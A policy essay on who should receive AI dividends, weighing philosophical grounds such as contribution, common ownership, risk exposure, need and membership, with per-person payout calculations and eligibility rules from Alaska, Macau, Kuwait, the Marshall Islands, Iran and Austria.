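- Everyone needs the earth as a whole in order to survive, whereas people need only the culture they grow up in, not the sum of human achievement.

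Risse acknowledges that giving babies different claims at birth looks bad when one of them is born in Haiti. He replies that the other grounds of justice would require large reforms to the world economy, and that the difference would stop being troubling after those reforms.

AI weakens Risse's point about maintenance more than the other two. He allows that producing many goods now requires a global context, but insists that the local context still matters a great deal. That is true of a Detroit car plant, but a language model trained on text from Lagos, Kraków and everywhere else is about as global as a product can be, although the engineers, the capital and many of the data centers are still in particular places. If Risse is right about the rest, the novelist has an unusually good claim for a foreigner, and the farmer needs to base a claim on something else.

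### Compensation for displacement

One purpose O'Keefe and colleagues gave for their windfall clause was to compensate people "rendered faultlessly unemployed". The argument is that AI companies and their customers gain by replacing workers who did nothing wrong, and that people who gain by imposing a loss on others should compensate them. The beneficiaries would be everyone, in any country, who loses work or pay to AI.

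This leaves out almost everyone in the test. The newborn and the farmer have no jobs to lose, and the roofer still has his. The novelist might qualify if readers switched to machine-written books, but she would then be claiming as a worker, not as a contributor.

One objection is that market economies don't normally treat such losses as debts. Email took work from letter carriers, but few people think its inventors owe them a pension. Those who base claims on these losses can reply that AI differs in scale. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a possible future in which many people become unemployable because machines outperform them at any productive task and retraining doesn't help. Someone who loses a job now can usually look for another, but looking would be useless for these people.

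If most workers lose out, compensation becomes something like a universal payment, and there is no point in working out who lost what. Compensation differs most from other reasons for a claim when displacement is limited and traceable, but that is also when the objection from ordinary competition is hardest to answer. Whether workers abroad could prove their losses is a separate question that depends on different evidence.

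### Exposure to AI's risks

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If companies build machines far more capable than humans and lose control of them, she could die along with everyone else. She bears this risk whether or not she agrees to it, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well.

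A bet works the same way. If someone stakes your house at a casino without asking you and wins, it would be odd for them to give you the house back and keep all the winnings.

Bostrom and colleagues generalize this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", which holds that people should receive compensation for the risk of harm, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm itself. Human extinction is an extreme example, since nobody would be left to pay. The principle covers at least everyone alive during the dangerous transition, including the roofer, the novelist and the farmer, as well as the newborn if she is born before it ends. A child born a week later never faced the risk, though it would be strange for a government to exclude her for that reason.

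Bostrom and colleagues qualify their own principle. Many useful activities, including most experiments and innovation, create small risks for strangers. If innovators had to pay for those risks but got no credit for benefits to strangers, they might innovate too little. An AI company could then argue that the girl will also get better medicines, and that these already compensate her for the risk. That might be right if the medicines reach her village. But she would then have a prediction of benefit instead of a claim, and the company would decide what she would accept.

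This reason also depends on whether the risk is real. Bostrom and colleagues assume superintelligence without trying to show that it is likely. Someone who thinks AI poses no large danger has no reason to accept a claim based on risk, but could still accept claims based on the other reasons.

Another argument for sharing doesn't depend on fairness. Nobody can be sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will own it, and an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. So most people should want insurance in which the winners share with everyone else. This argument weakens over time, because people who can already see that their country's companies are winning have less reason to want this insurance.

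The political philosopher Robert Goodin reaches a similarly broad conclusion about who should have a vote. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) starts from the common idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected depends on which option wins, and even on which options reach the agenda. Goodin therefore argues that the principle has to cover everyone who might possibly be affected, which in practice could mean nearly everyone on earth.

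This principle is about power and doesn't show that anyone should get a check, but it does cast doubt on how countries would write eligibility rules. If American citizens vote to limit an AI dividend to American citizens, the people they exclude had no vote on the decision. Replying that those people aren't members is a bit circular, because the vote was about who counts.

### Need, whatever its cause

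In November 1971, as nine million refugees from East Bengal faced hunger and disease, the philosopher Peter Singer made a case for helping them that did not depend on who had caused their suffering. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote that the suffering was not inevitable, because richer nations could do a great deal to reduce it. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* sums up the essay in the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

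This is the only ground on the list that puts the farmer in Malawi first because of her own situation. The newborn, the roofer and the novelist would be paid only after people who are worse off, and might get nothing if the money ran out. The argument therefore fits badly with a dividend that pays everyone the same.

Distance doesn't weaken it much. Singer writes in *Outsiders* (2004) that, as far as he knows, nobody has disputed his claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference. Distance can matter indirectly if it makes donors less certain that help will reach the right person, but that is a question about payment systems and has practical answers.

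The more serious difficulty is that a claim based on poverty has no connection to AI. If the farmer has a claim because she is poor, she has it against anyone with money to spare, including people who got rich selling shampoo. A drafter then can't explain why an AI fund in particular has to pay her. Pogge points out another weakness. People who accept that they ought to help often feel free to choose their own causes, such as a church or a medical charity, over strangers on the other side of the world. He tries to build a stronger duty by arguing that rich countries impose an economic order that keeps people poor, so paying them would be a way to stop harming them.

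Bostrom and colleagues give the best reason to connect need to AI, which is that AI might produce so much money. They imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. It would matter enormously that such a state gave something, but hardly at all whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Even someone who thinks foreigners' needs count for very little can agree that the state should give something.

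### Membership of a political community

Most national plans probably assume, without saying so, that a country's wealth belongs first to its members. Michael Walzer defended a version of this view in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that people share goods according to meanings they have worked out together, and that the political community comes closest to having such meanings in common. He concluded that membership is the first good a community distributes, because all its other distributions depend on who belongs.

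Michael Blake, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), bases the claim on state coercion rather than shared culture. A state forces people to obey its laws and pay its taxes, so it owes each of them a justification. Part of that justification is that its property and tax rules don't leave some of them unfairly behind the others. Foreigners can demand enough to live a decent life, but they can't complain merely because they have less than Americans, since America's tax code doesn't govern them. Thomas Nagel reaches a similar conclusion in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), adding that a state also acts in the name of the people it coerces. He thinks that outside the state, people have humanitarian duties to relieve severe need but no duty to make incomes more equal.

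All three would pay the newborn, and none would give the novelist or the farmer an equal share. American law governs the roofer every day and takes part of his wages. If coercion creates the claim, he has one, and the teacher who moved to Portugal has a weaker one than we might expect for a citizen. Nagel's addition complicates this, since it is harder to say that the law acts in the roofer's name when the government is trying to remove him. Walzer argued that a democracy that admits guest workers to do its work must offer them citizenship, but he was thinking of workers whom the state had invited, so his argument doesn't apply directly to the roofer.

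Joseph Carens objects to giving birthplace this much weight. In a 1987 essay he compared citizenship in a rich democracy to feudal privilege, an unearned, inherited status that greatly improves a person's chances in life. In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), Ayelet Shachar compares citizenship to inherited property. Countries tax large inheritances, so she proposes a levy on the inherited advantage of citizenship, to be spent on people born in poorer countries. An AI dividend limited to citizens would make citizenship more valuable and so strengthen the case for her levy.

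Risse replies that birthplace isn't only luck. Nicholas's community has a duty to raise him, and he will help to sustain it in turn. That explains why Americans owe Nicholas things they don't owe Nazaire, such as a school place, but it doesn't obviously explain why they should keep money that their companies earned by using writing and serving customers from all over the world. Membership seems better suited to dividing what a community made together than to settling what belongs to the community.

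In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), Carens sets aside the case for open borders and argues that people become members of a society by living in it, whatever their legal status, and that their claims grow stronger the longer they stay. This argument is more useful to a drafter than his criticism of borders. On this account, the roofer has a strong claim after fifteen years, and the newborn has a claim because she will grow up there.

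The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of UBI, justifies it with a reason that applies worldwide but would begin with national payments. He regards most of people's income as a gift from nature, past inventions and accumulated capital, which isn't tied to any nation, and a basic income as a fair way of dividing it. Yet in *Basic Income* (2017), he and Yannick Vanderborght would have each country pay its tax residents, a test that they say excludes tourists and undocumented migrants. The roofer, who does pay taxes, is an awkward case for this test. Van Parijs treats national schemes as a place to start and a worldwide basic income as the long-term goal. He has also proposed a "eurodividend" averaging €200 a month for every legal resident of the European Union, funded by a tax on consumption.

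### Where the grounds agree

The table applies each ground to the four people. Contribution, common ownership and membership each have two rows because their defenders disagree about who qualifies.

| Ground | Newborn in Ohio | Roofer in Atlanta | Novelist in Lagos | Farmer in Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, paid to contributors | No | Only for anything he wrote | Yes | Hard to show |
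| Contribution, paid to all heirs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common ownership, equal shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common ownership, for the global poor | No | No | Only if very poor | Yes |
| Displacement | No | Not while he has work | If AI cuts her sales | No |
| Exposure to risk | Yes, if born in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Need | After poorer people | After poorer people | Depends on her income | Near the front |
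| Membership, by citizenship | Yes | No | No | No |
| Membership, by living under the law | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Three different arguments support paying everyone on earth: that all people inherit human knowledge, that they own the planet equally, and that AI endangers them all. A drafter who wants a worldwide dividend doesn't have to decide which is correct. *The Missing Institution*, by the Windfall Trust researcher Yelizarova, takes roughly this approach, basing a global dividend on both collective human knowledge and shared exposure to the economic upheaval AI may bring. She would start with the poorest communities and then expand. That order also satisfies people who care only about need, at least for the first several years, and they may not much mind the later expansion.

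The roofer qualifies more often than his legal status would suggest. Only the rows based on citizenship exclude him because of his immigration status. A drafter can still leave him out, but would have to defend that as immigration policy, for example by arguing that payments would encourage others to come without permission.

Only one row of the table gives the novelist a strong claim without also covering nearly everybody, and that claim is the hardest to turn into a payment. If the aim is to reward authors, a license fee would probably suit her better than a dividend. Equal Right suggests a royalty on training data, modeled on compulsory music licenses, but would pay the money into a common fund rather than to individual authors.

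### When a national payout can rest on a worldwide contribution

The contribution argument is a fairly good reason to think that AI's owners don't deserve all of the profits, but it isn't enough by itself to show that the rest belongs to Americans. Anyone who accepts the argument and wants a national dividend needs another premise, and there are three reasonable candidates.

The simplest argument for limiting the benefits to citizens is that only states can tax. There is no world treasury, so if the US government doesn't collect the money, the shareholders keep it. This is a good reason for the government to collect the money but not to keep all of it, just as a neighbor who recovers a stolen bicycle doesn't become its owner. Under Pogge's dividend, Saudi Arabia would keep full control of its oil, and the poor would hold something like preferred stock, which pays out but carries no vote.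 A national AI fund could work the same way, with Americans making all the decisions and people abroad receiving a fixed minority share.

Reciprocity supports a larger national share. In the interview with Lardner, Daly defends progressive taxes by arguing that people who got more from society owe more back. American taxpayers funded much early computing research, and they pay for the courts and the power grid that AI companies rely on. If the companies' profits come partly from those investments and partly from the world's writing, taxpayers have a special claim only to the first part. Nobody knows how big each part is, and any percentage in a bill would be a political compromise. Reciprocity also favors people who pay in, so it includes the roofer but doesn't directly support the claim of a citizen who has spent her life abroad.

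The most ambitious defense is that every state should pay its own people. Goodin developed it carefully in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), arguing that people's duties to compatriots are really general duties to humanity, which the world divides among states because somebody has to be responsible for each person. Hospitals similarly assign each patient to a particular doctor. On this view, the newborn gets her payment from the US government because it is responsible for her, not because she matters more than a baby in Malawi.

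On Goodin's account, though, a responsibility stays with whoever it was assigned to only while they can meet it. If a doctor can't treat a patient, others at the hospital must. Malawi could collect no more from AI companies than the Philippines could, so if the farmer has a claim to part of the world's AI wealth, responsibility for it passes to governments that can pay.

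## Calculating what each choice of group pays per person

The case for paying the farmer in Malawi is easier to judge if we know what it would cost the bus driver in Ohio. For a fund that pays out a set percentage of its value each year, the calculation is:

payment per person = fund value × payout rate ÷ number of recipients

Choosing a group changes only the number of recipients, but that can be anything from a few million people to more than eight billion.

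### The Sanders fund

The fund in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would pay out 5% of its $7 trillion value, or $350 billion, each year. The Census Bureau estimated the US population at about 342 million in mid-2025, so each resident would get $1,023 a year if all the money went on checks.

About 24 million of those residents are not citizens. Paying only the other 318 million would raise the payment to $1,101. Each citizen would get about $77 more a year, or $1.50 a week. Estimates of the number of citizens living abroad run from about 4 million to 9 million. Including them would lower the citizens' payment to between $1,070 and $1,087.

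The world has more than 8.2 billion people, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Sharing $350 billion among all of them gives $43 each. Sharing it only among the poorest fifth, as Pogge might, gives $213 each.

The fund could pay each person a lot if the group were small. If AI put ten million Americans out of work and only they were paid, each would receive $35,000. But the fund wouldn't be enough if AI displaced far more workers. Prospect puts US workers' earnings at almost $12 trillion in 2024, and the fund's $350 billion would replace only about 3 percent of that.

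Norway is also a misleading model for the United States because its population is much smaller. Norway's fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, by Prospect's figures. Sanders's fund would be about three times as large in total but hold only about $20,500 per US resident.

### Anthropic's 5 percent

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund was worth $70.3 billion at the $83 price at which the company sold shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic hasn't announced a payout rate. At 5 percent, the fund would pay out $3.5 billion a year, which is about $10 per US resident or 43 cents per person on Earth. Giving away the whole fund at once would provide a one-time payment of $206 per US resident or $8.57 per person worldwide.

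These sums are a decent reason to choose "specific populations" instead. Malawi has about 22 million people, so the same $3.5 billion would pay each of them $160 a year, more than a quarter of the average income there.

The fund could grow faster than the company. If the share price rose by half and the board added the extra 2 percent it has discussed, the fund would own 7 percent of a company worth 1.5 times as much, and every payment above would be 2.1 times as large. The Associated Press reports that, with pledges by founders and employees, roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares are meant for the "public good". Including all of those shares would quadruple the original payments, but the founders and employees will presumably want to choose their own causes.

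Anyone repeating this calculation should multiply the fund's number of shares by the share price rather than take 5 percent of the company value reported in newspapers. ABC News valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion when the shares closed at $97.17. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, gives a low of $999.5 billion five days later, when the shares touched $75.61. The share price had fallen by 22 percent, but the reported value had fallen by 43 percent. The higher valuation probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, found a similar ambiguity in the company's prospectus before the sale.

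### A windfall clause at 5 percent of world output

Suppose a company had signed the windfall clause that O’Keefe and colleagues sketched, and its yearly profits before income tax reached 5 percent of world output. It would owe:

- nothing on the first 0.1 percent of world output
- 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, which is 0.009 percent of world output
- 20 percent of the remaining 4 percent, which is 0.8 percent of world output

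The total is 0.809 percent of world output. World output is now around $120 trillion, so the company would make $6 trillion and owe $971 billion. That is $118 for every person on Earth, or about $167 if only adults are paid. No payout rate applies here, because the company would pay a new sum each year it made such profits.

The amount depends heavily on how far profits exceed 1 percent of world output. A company with profits of exactly 1 percent would owe $10.8 billion, or $1.32 per person. One with five times that profit would owe ninety times as much. No AI developer is close to either level. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had been profit, a year at that rate would fall short of the $120 billion above which a company would owe anything.

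The table compares the three sources of money. The Windfall Clause column is hypothetical, and its money was never meant only for Americans, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

| Group | Number of people | Sanders fund, $350 billion a year | Anthropic's fund at 5 percent, $3.5 billion a year | Windfall clause, $971 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens living in the US | 318 million | $1,101 | $11 | $3,053 |
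| All US residents | 342 million | $1,023 | $10 | $2,839 |
| Poorest fifth of humanity | 1.64 billion | $213 | $2.14 | $592 |
| Everyone on Earth | 8.2 billion | $43 | $0.43 | $118 |

### What the same payment is worth at different incomes

If everyone on Earth is paid, the $43 each person receives may be trivial to some people and useful to others. Economists represent this difference with a utility function, a formula that converts income into a measure of how well off someone is. A common choice is the logarithm. If someone's income is y and the payment is b, the gain is ln(y + b) − ln(y), which depends only on the ratio of b to y. Under this formula, doubling a person's income does the same amount of good whether they start with $600 or $60,000.

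A gentler alternative uses the square root of income. Extra money still matters less to richer people, but the difference is smaller. The table compares three round incomes, very roughly those of the farmer, the call-center agent in Manila and the bus driver.

| Yearly income | $43 as a share of income | Value of one extra dollar, logarithm | Value of one extra dollar, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
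| $600 | 7.2 percent | 100 | 10 |
| $6,000 | 0.72 percent | 10 | 3.2 |
| $60,000 | 0.07 percent | 1 | 1 |

On the logarithmic view, a payment of $10.23 would do the farmer as much good as $1,023 would do the bus driver. On the square-root view, she would need $106. The hundredfold ratio in the table applies only to the first dollar, because as a payment makes a poor person less poor, each further dollar helps less. If both received $1,023, her gain on the logarithmic view would be about 59 times his.

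Suppose, crudely, that every American lives on $60,000 and everyone else on $6,000. Spreading the $350 billion across the world would do nearly ten times as much good as spending it on Americans if utility is logarithmic, and about three times as much if utility follows the square root of income. The government would favor the national payment only if it counted an American's welfare more than ten times as heavily as a foreigner's in the first case, or a little over three times as heavily in the second. Many voters may weigh welfare this way. Nagel would deny that a government has to maximize total welfare worldwide.

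These calculations assume that the same curve describes everyone, that gains to different people can be added together, and that income is a good guide to how people live. Income is a less reliable guide for a farmer who eats much of what she grows. The choice of curve is also a judgment, though the square root probably flattens too slowly. The British Treasury's guidance on weighing costs and benefits uses a curve that flattens somewhat faster than the logarithm, and on that curve the farmer's extra dollar would be worth about 400 times the bus driver's.

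A dollar exchanged for Malawian kwacha buys perhaps three times as much as it does in Ohio. With logarithmic utility, this doesn't affect the comparison as long as the income and the payment are both in ordinary exchange-rate dollars, because lower prices increase what both can buy by the same proportion. With square-root utility, the farmer's advantage would rise from 10 to about 17. A common mistake is to adjust the farmer's income for low prices but not her payment, which makes the payment look a third as valuable as it is.

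### What one more recipient costs the others

Sanders's fund would share out a fixed sum. Call the yearly sum F and the number of members N, so that each receives F/N. If one more person joins, each receives F/(N + 1), and every existing member loses:

F/N − F/(N + 1) = F/(N(N + 1))

If $350 billion a year is split equally among 342 million members, adding one person reduces each member's payment by about three-millionths of a dollar. Together, these reductions equal the $1,023 that the newcomer receives. Adding a million people would reduce each member's payment by about $3 a year.

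Births lower each person's payment just as immigration does. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, which would lower each person's payment by about $11 before counting deaths. Net immigration was about 1.3 million in the year to mid-2025, which would lower it by about $4.

The stock market matters far more than either. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days. They closed at $81.91 on November 24, 16 percent below the first day's close. If a fund held only those shares and paid US residents, a lasting fall of that size would reduce each payment as much as adding 64 million recipients would.

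A government could instead promise a fixed payment, such as $1,000 for each member. A newcomer then doesn't change anyone else's check but costs the treasury $1,000, which must come from taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere. The total cost of a newcomer is about the same, but different people bear it. A retired bus driver and a surgeon lose the same amount when a fixed sum is divided equally, but the surgeon probably loses more under a fixed payment because she pays more tax.

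Dividing a fixed sum among members gives each of them a small, visible reason to want fewer members, since every newcomer reduces their share. Some Native American tribes that share casino income have removed people from their rolls. If each person instead receives a fixed payment, the cost of adding members is less visible, which may help newcomers at first. But a legislature worried about the total cost can let inflation erode the payment, and existing members then share that cost.

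### When existing members gain

So far the newcomer has only taken money out. Suppose that she also adds an amount a to the fund. Existing members gain if their new share is larger than the old one:

(F + a)/(N + 1) > F/N

Multiplying both sides by N(N + 1) gives NF + Na > NF + F, which simplifies to a > F/N, so she has to add more than the current payment per person. Hardly anyone would add $1,023 a year to a fund made of AI shares, except perhaps some engineers at AI companies.

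But newcomers also pay ordinary taxes. Let t be the taxes someone pays minus the cost of the public services she uses. With millions of members, the existing ones gain as a group when a + t is greater than the payment, under either a fixed sum or a fixed payment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse in Houston pays $9,000 a year in taxes and uses $6,000 worth of services. Everyone else is then about $2,000 better off in total, even after she receives her $1,023. Under a fixed sum they might not notice, because their checks shrink while her taxes go into the general budget.

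This calculation shows whether the others gain from having the nurse both in the country and on the list. Since she already lives in Houston, a drafter usually has to decide only whether to add her to the list. If she would stay and pay the same taxes without the dividend, adding her costs the others $1,023. Her taxes count in favor of including her only if the payment affects whether she comes, stays or works. People who argue that immigrants contribute more than they receive and people who argue that each new recipient is a cost can both be right, because they are making different comparisons.

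A newborn citizen costs the public budget more than she contributes for about two decades, since she uses schools and pays almost no tax. Few people would deny her a payment for that reason, so most of us probably don't choose members by what they add to the budget.

### Finding the cash and delivering it

The fund's $7 trillion would be in company shares rather than cash. Under Sanders's bill, no payment could require the fund to sell its shares, so the $350 billion would have to come from dividends or from sales that the fund chose to make. Many AI companies pay tiny dividends or none, and one heading in Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's prospectus is "There Will Be No Dividends". If the companies paid dividends averaging 0.5 percent of their value, the fund would collect $35 billion, or about $102 per US resident. For the fund to collect the full $350 billion in dividends, the companies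 would have to pay out $700 billion, because half would go to private shareholders.

Selling shares is easier but uses up the fund. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, 60 percent would be left after ten years, and the fund would keep its value only if share prices rose by about 5.3 percent a year. Prospect doubts that AI companies are worth what investors pay, and suggests that the government could end up with a share of businesses "spending billions to collect millions". Mowshowitz is more positive about Anthropic and puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. That is good for a young company, but far short of 5 percent a year on more than $1 trillion.

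The bill itself would affect the share price. The fund's representatives on company boards could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. That may be the right policy, but it would probably make the shares worth less than was assumed in the $7 trillion estimate.

The bill also deducts the cost of running the fund before paying anyone, and small payments are expensive to deliver relative to their size. If identifying and paying each person cost $3 a year, that would be 0.3 percent of a $1,023 payment to each US resident, 7 percent of a $43 payment to everyone on Earth, and seven times the 43-cent payment from Anthropic's fund.

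## Choosing between citizenship, legal status and residence

Leaving non-citizens out of a payment from the Sanders fund would raise each American's check by about 8 percent. In Kuwait, where foreigners outnumber citizens by about two to one, the same choice roughly triples the payment. If a country excludes a fraction s of its residents, everyone else's payment is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Citizens therefore gain most from a citizens-only rule where it excludes the largest share of residents.

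Most governments that pay cash combine tests of citizenship, legal status and residence. Details such as which visas count and which absences officials excuse often matter more than whether the rule is said to cover "citizens" or "residents".

### Alaska's residents and their intentions

To get a 2024 dividend, an Alaskan had to have lived in the state for all of 2023 and, when applying, intend to stay indefinitely. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements* also rules out anyone who claimed residence elsewhere in the meantime. Officials can't observe intent, so they look for evidence of it. According to the division's *Immigration* page, a newcomer must be in Alaska and take at least one further step to establish residence before the qualifying year starts.

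The state's Supreme Court used a similar definition in a dispute over a legislative candidate. According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court decides key question*, the ruling defines an Alaskan as someone who is physically in the state and intends to make a permanent home there. Residence can begin even if the person then leaves to fetch their belongings.

Alaska doesn't require citizenship. The Alaska Statutes (2024) admit US citizens, "an alien lawfully admitted for permanent residence", refugees and people whom the federal government has granted asylum. The list doesn't include people still waiting for an asylum decision. The Division interprets the permanent residence phrase by checking whether a person's visa lets them intend to stay. A visa that requires its holder to keep a home in another country disqualifies them, however long they have been in Alaska. If the nurse in Houston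 moved to Anchorage, she could qualify after a full calendar year. Neither the roofer nor the fruit picker could qualify, even if the fruit picker spent nine months of every year in an Alaskan cannery.

None of the statute's four groups clearly covers people born in American Samoa, who are US nationals but neither citizens nor aliens. When they apply, the Division asks for an original birth certificate. A federal dividend for "citizens" would leave them out unless the law added "and nationals".

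Alaska's dividend rules treat long absences differently depending on the reason. Anyone may spend up to 180 days a year outside the state for any reason. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Absence Guidelines* list the reasons accepted for longer absences, including full-time study, military service, medical treatment, the Peace Corps and training for the US Olympic team. People with one of these reasons need to have spent only 72 consecutive hours in Alaska during the previous two years. In the Division's example, a soldier stationed in Georgia since July 2021 qualifies for the 2024 dividend because he came back from June 6 to June 11, 2023. An engineer who worked in Texas for seven months of 2023 would not qualify.

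Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend Division presumes that someone is no longer a resident if they have spent more than 180 days away in each of five consecutive years. To overturn this, the applicant needs strong evidence that they spent at least 30 days in the state over those years and still intend to return. Alaska's test therefore depends more on a person's ties to the state, and on whether the state approves of their reason for leaving, than on where they spent the year.

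The state also denies the dividend to anyone sentenced or jailed for a felony during the qualifying year, and to anyone jailed for a misdemeanor that year who has enough earlier convictions. In one appeal decided by the State of Alaska, a woman with previous misdemeanors lost her 2024 dividend because she had spent three days in jail for violating her probation. The exclusion affects Alaska Native people far more than others. *Wrongfully convicted Alaskans can now apply for withheld PFDs under new law* (Smith, 2026) reports that they make up less than 20 percent of the population but made up 40 percent of prisoners in 2025.

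The new law Smith describes, which took effect in September 2026, lets people claim past dividends if a court has overturned their convictions. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Kawasaki, called the missing payments a loss of "personal property" and the law "restoration and not compensation". But if the dividend is property, withholding it from a guilty prisoner amounts to an extra fine that no judge imposed.

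In 2024 Alaska had 741,147 residents, of whom about 75,000 didn't apply, judging by the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The state paid 624,489 people and had not paid about 42,000 other applicants. That leaves 16 percent of the population without a dividend, but the figures don't separate newcomers, foreigners, prisoners and people who never applied. They also include some recipients, such as the soldier in Georgia, who may not be counted in the population. The payment was $1,702 that year. In 2026 it is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

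Rules this detailed produce disputes. Griffin (2012), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership in the State's Political Community*, traces lawsuits over minimum residency, citizenship and felony convictions. (The best known, *Zobel v. Williams*, concerned a plan to pay more for longer residence.)

### Two amounts in Macau

Macau, a Chinese territory whose economy depends largely on casinos, has shared part of its budget with residents since 2008. It pays 10,000 patacas (about $1,250) a year to each permanent resident and 6,000 patacas (about $750) to each non-permanent one. People usually become permanent residents after living there for seven years, whatever their nationality, so foreigners can receive the full amount.

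A Filipino domestic worker in Macau normally receives nothing, because the territory treats people on ordinary foreign work permits as non-residents and doesn't count their years there toward residence. These workers and foreign students make up roughly a sixth of the people living in Macau. The lower rate applies only to migrants whom the government has already accepted as residents, though it is often taken as Macau's treatment of migrants in general.

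For its first 17 years, the scheme did not require recipients to spend a minimum number of days in Macau. It paid somewhat more people than lived there, because permanent residents who had moved away kept their identity cards and their payments. *Gov't enforces restrictions on cash handouts* (Marques, 2025) reports that the government changed this after a public outcry. Recipients must now have spent at least 183 days of the previous year in the territory.

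The Macao SAR Government's *The Executive Council completed the discussion on the draft Administrative Regulation* (2025) exempts people under 22 with an eligible parent and recipients of disability benefits from the day count. It also treats eight kinds of absence as time in Macau. Several of these reflect the city's close ties to the mainland. People aged 65 or over may live anywhere in mainland China, and others may work in the nearby cities of the Greater Bay Area. A 70-year-old can therefore keep her payment if she moves to Guangzhou, but not if she moves to Lisbon. That may be good regional policy, but it means the day count partly tests whether people go where the government wants them to.

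*2026 cash handouts to start on July 1* (Macau Post Daily, 2026) describes the 183-day rule as the first major change since the scheme began. *Cash handouts to begin July 1 under 183-day residency requirement* (Lei, 2026) reports that the government kept the rule and the amounts for 2026.

### Payments for citizens only

In January 2011 the emir of Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600, to every citizen, along with free basic foods for more than a year. Kuwait had about 3.6 million residents, of whom roughly 1.15 million were citizens. If the government had split the cash among all residents, each would have received about 320 dinars.

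The gift also left out around 100,000 stateless people, known as the bidoon, many of whose families had lived in Kuwait for generations. A few weeks later they protested to demand citizenship and the services that come with it, though the Arab uprisings that winter probably influenced the timing more than the gift did. If other countries also limit their dividends to citizens, stateless people like the bidoon will not receive those either. People can also lose their citizenship. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked that of tens of thousands of people, including many women who had acquired it through marriage.

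Saudi Arabia's Citizen Account, which began in 2017, is means-tested and limited to Saudis, so it isn't a dividend in the usual sense. The government designed it to soften the effect of energy subsidy cuts and a new sales tax. Foreigners, who make up about 40 percent of the population, pay the same higher prices without the compensation. The scheme makes exceptions for some families that include both Saudis and foreigners, covering foreign wives of Saudi men and children of Saudi mothers, among others. Any government that limits payments to citizens has to decide how to treat such households.

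In the Marshall Islands, limiting a basic income to citizens seems to exclude hardly any residents. The country's quarterly payment, Enra, goes to citizens who live there, whatever their age or income. In August 2026, 40,714 people received $215.85 each, according to the Marshall Islands Journal's *Enra payment distributed* (2026). Nematova and Ryu's *Beyond Cash* puts the population at 42,418 in 2021, so the comparison is approximate because the figures are five years apart.

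The rule excludes mostly Marshallese who live abroad. The IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) notes that about a third of the population has reportedly moved to the United States since 2011. The scheme was partly meant to slow that emigration, as the headline of RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* indicates, and paying emigrants would have defeated that aim. Nematova and Ryu say it is still unclear whether Enra changes anyone's decision to leave.

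Enra also shows how payments shrink when a fixed sum is divided among more people. Johnson (2025), in *Enrā week in RMI*, reported a first payment of $201.92 to 33,119 registered citizens. By the second payment the list had grown to 40,610, and each person got about $160. Johnson (2026) reports that the World Bank then added $1.6 million a quarter, which brought the payment back to about $200, and that officials began comparing the list with immigration records. They planned to remove about 410 people who had been abroad for more than 90 days without an accepted reason, such as study or medical treatment.

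Removing those people saved about 1 percent of the money, far less than the World Bank added. The check probably did more to reassure people that their neighbors in Arkansas weren't collecting payments than to save money. The RMI Compact Trust Fund Committee (2026) approved $32 million for citizens residing in the country for the year starting in October 2026. The IMF would prefer that the government replace Enra with a scheme aimed at people in greater need.

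A Marshallese family that moves to Anchorage loses Enra after 90 days. An agreement between the two countries lets them live in the United States, and the Alaskan authorities will consider them for the dividend if they can show they mean to stay.

### Compensation for higher prices in Iran and Austria

Iran and Austria both raised the price of fuel and gave the public cash in return, but they treated foreigners in opposite ways.

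In December 2010 Iran cut its subsidies on energy and bread, and the price of rationed gasoline quadrupled overnight. To compensate, the government paid 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official rate, for each Iranian living in the country, and nearly all of them signed up. The two to three million Afghans in Iran, roughly 3 or 4 percent of the population, paid the new prices but got no payment. In 2011 the UN refugee agency reported that Afghans going home often mentioned the loss of the subsidies. It is hard to say how many would have left anyway, because Iran was also deporting people and its economy was deteriorating. Iranians' advantage didn't last, because the payment stayed the same for years while prices rose several times over.

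Austria introduced a carbon price on heating and motor fuel in October 2022 and returned the money through a yearly payment, the Klimabonus. According to the Klimabonus *Frequently Asked Questions*, people qualified if they had their registered main residence in Austria for at least 183 days of the year, "regardless of age, origin, or citizenship". Foreigners also needed the legal right to live there. In 2024 adults received between €145 and €290, with higher payments in areas with poor public transport, and children received half.

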